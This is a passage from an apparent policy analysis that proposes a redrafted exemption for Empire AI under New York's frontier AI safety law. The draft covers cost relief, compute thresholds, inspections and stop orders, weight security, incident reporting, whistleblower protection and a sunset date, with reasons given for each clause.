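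| Publication would reveal secrets | Confidential reports to a reviewer with security clearance |
| Delay would help a rival | A short waiver of checks before use, with testing soon afterwards |
| A military model is meant to cause harm | Relief from duties to block that ability, but not from duties to control and secure the model |
| The model has a narrow purpose | An exemption for models trained from scratch that can do only one kind of task |
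| Someone must study AI that others may not build | Permission for each training run, from an overseer outside the lab |

### Redrafting New York's exemption

The best reason for exempting Empire AI is that compliance would take money from public research. That supports some relief from costs, but not an exemption from the whole act. The draft here would replace Empire AI's present exemption. "The office" is New York's AI regulator, part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

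| Draft clause | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Empire AI need not pay a share of the office's costs, file a disclosure statement or pay for outside assessors. The office will assess its models instead. | This saves research money and names each duty it lifts, so future duties apply automatically. |
| If Empire AI trains a frontier model, every other duty of a large frontier developer applies to it, whatever its revenue. | A lab that lives on grants can't escape through the revenue test, and the duty to report accidents applies. |
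| The relief ends before Empire AI starts a training run of more than 2 × 10^26 operations, or when the office finds that a model could pose a catastrophic risk. | The relief covers only models near the bottom of the frontier range. |
| Empire AI may follow a different safety rule if the office finds that it gives equal or greater protection. The office must withdraw approval if this changes. | Researchers can adapt the rules, but can't approve their own changes. |
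| The office may inspect Empire AI and order it to stop training or using a model. Empire AI may appeal to a court, but must obey in the meantime. | The overseer can act before an accident, and a judge can correct its mistakes. |
| Empire AI must secure model weights to a standard set by the office, and outside experts must test its security each year. | Describing security isn't enough. |
| The relief ends before anyone outside Empire AI's member institutions receives a model or access to it, except for contained testing. The recipient takes on a developer's duties. | A company can't use Empire AI to avoid the act. |
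| Empire AI must monitor its models and report any unauthorised action against an outside system within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. | The act's present definition misses many near misses. |
| Nobody may punish a person for reporting a danger that the person reasonably believes exists. The office must respond within 20 working days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. | Visiting researchers and contractors get protection too, and managers can't ignore a complaint. |
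| The state may not buy Empire AI more computing power while it is disobeying an order from the office. | Disobedience has a cost that a fine might not. |
| These clauses apply to anyone who trains a frontier model on Empire AI's computers. | A member university can't avoid them by running the project itself. |
| The relief expires on 31 December 2028 unless the legislature renews it. | Legislators will have seen the office's first yearly report, and Empire AI's new computing centre should be running. |

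The legislature would also have to amend the separate exemption for academic research, which Columbia or Cornell could otherwise claim for a model they trained on Empire AI's computers.

In some ways this draft is stricter than repealing Empire AI's exemption, because a repeal alone might leave Empire AI with only a small developer's duties. To treat Empire AI exactly like a private lab of the same size, a legislature could instead replace the revenue test with a spending test for all developers.
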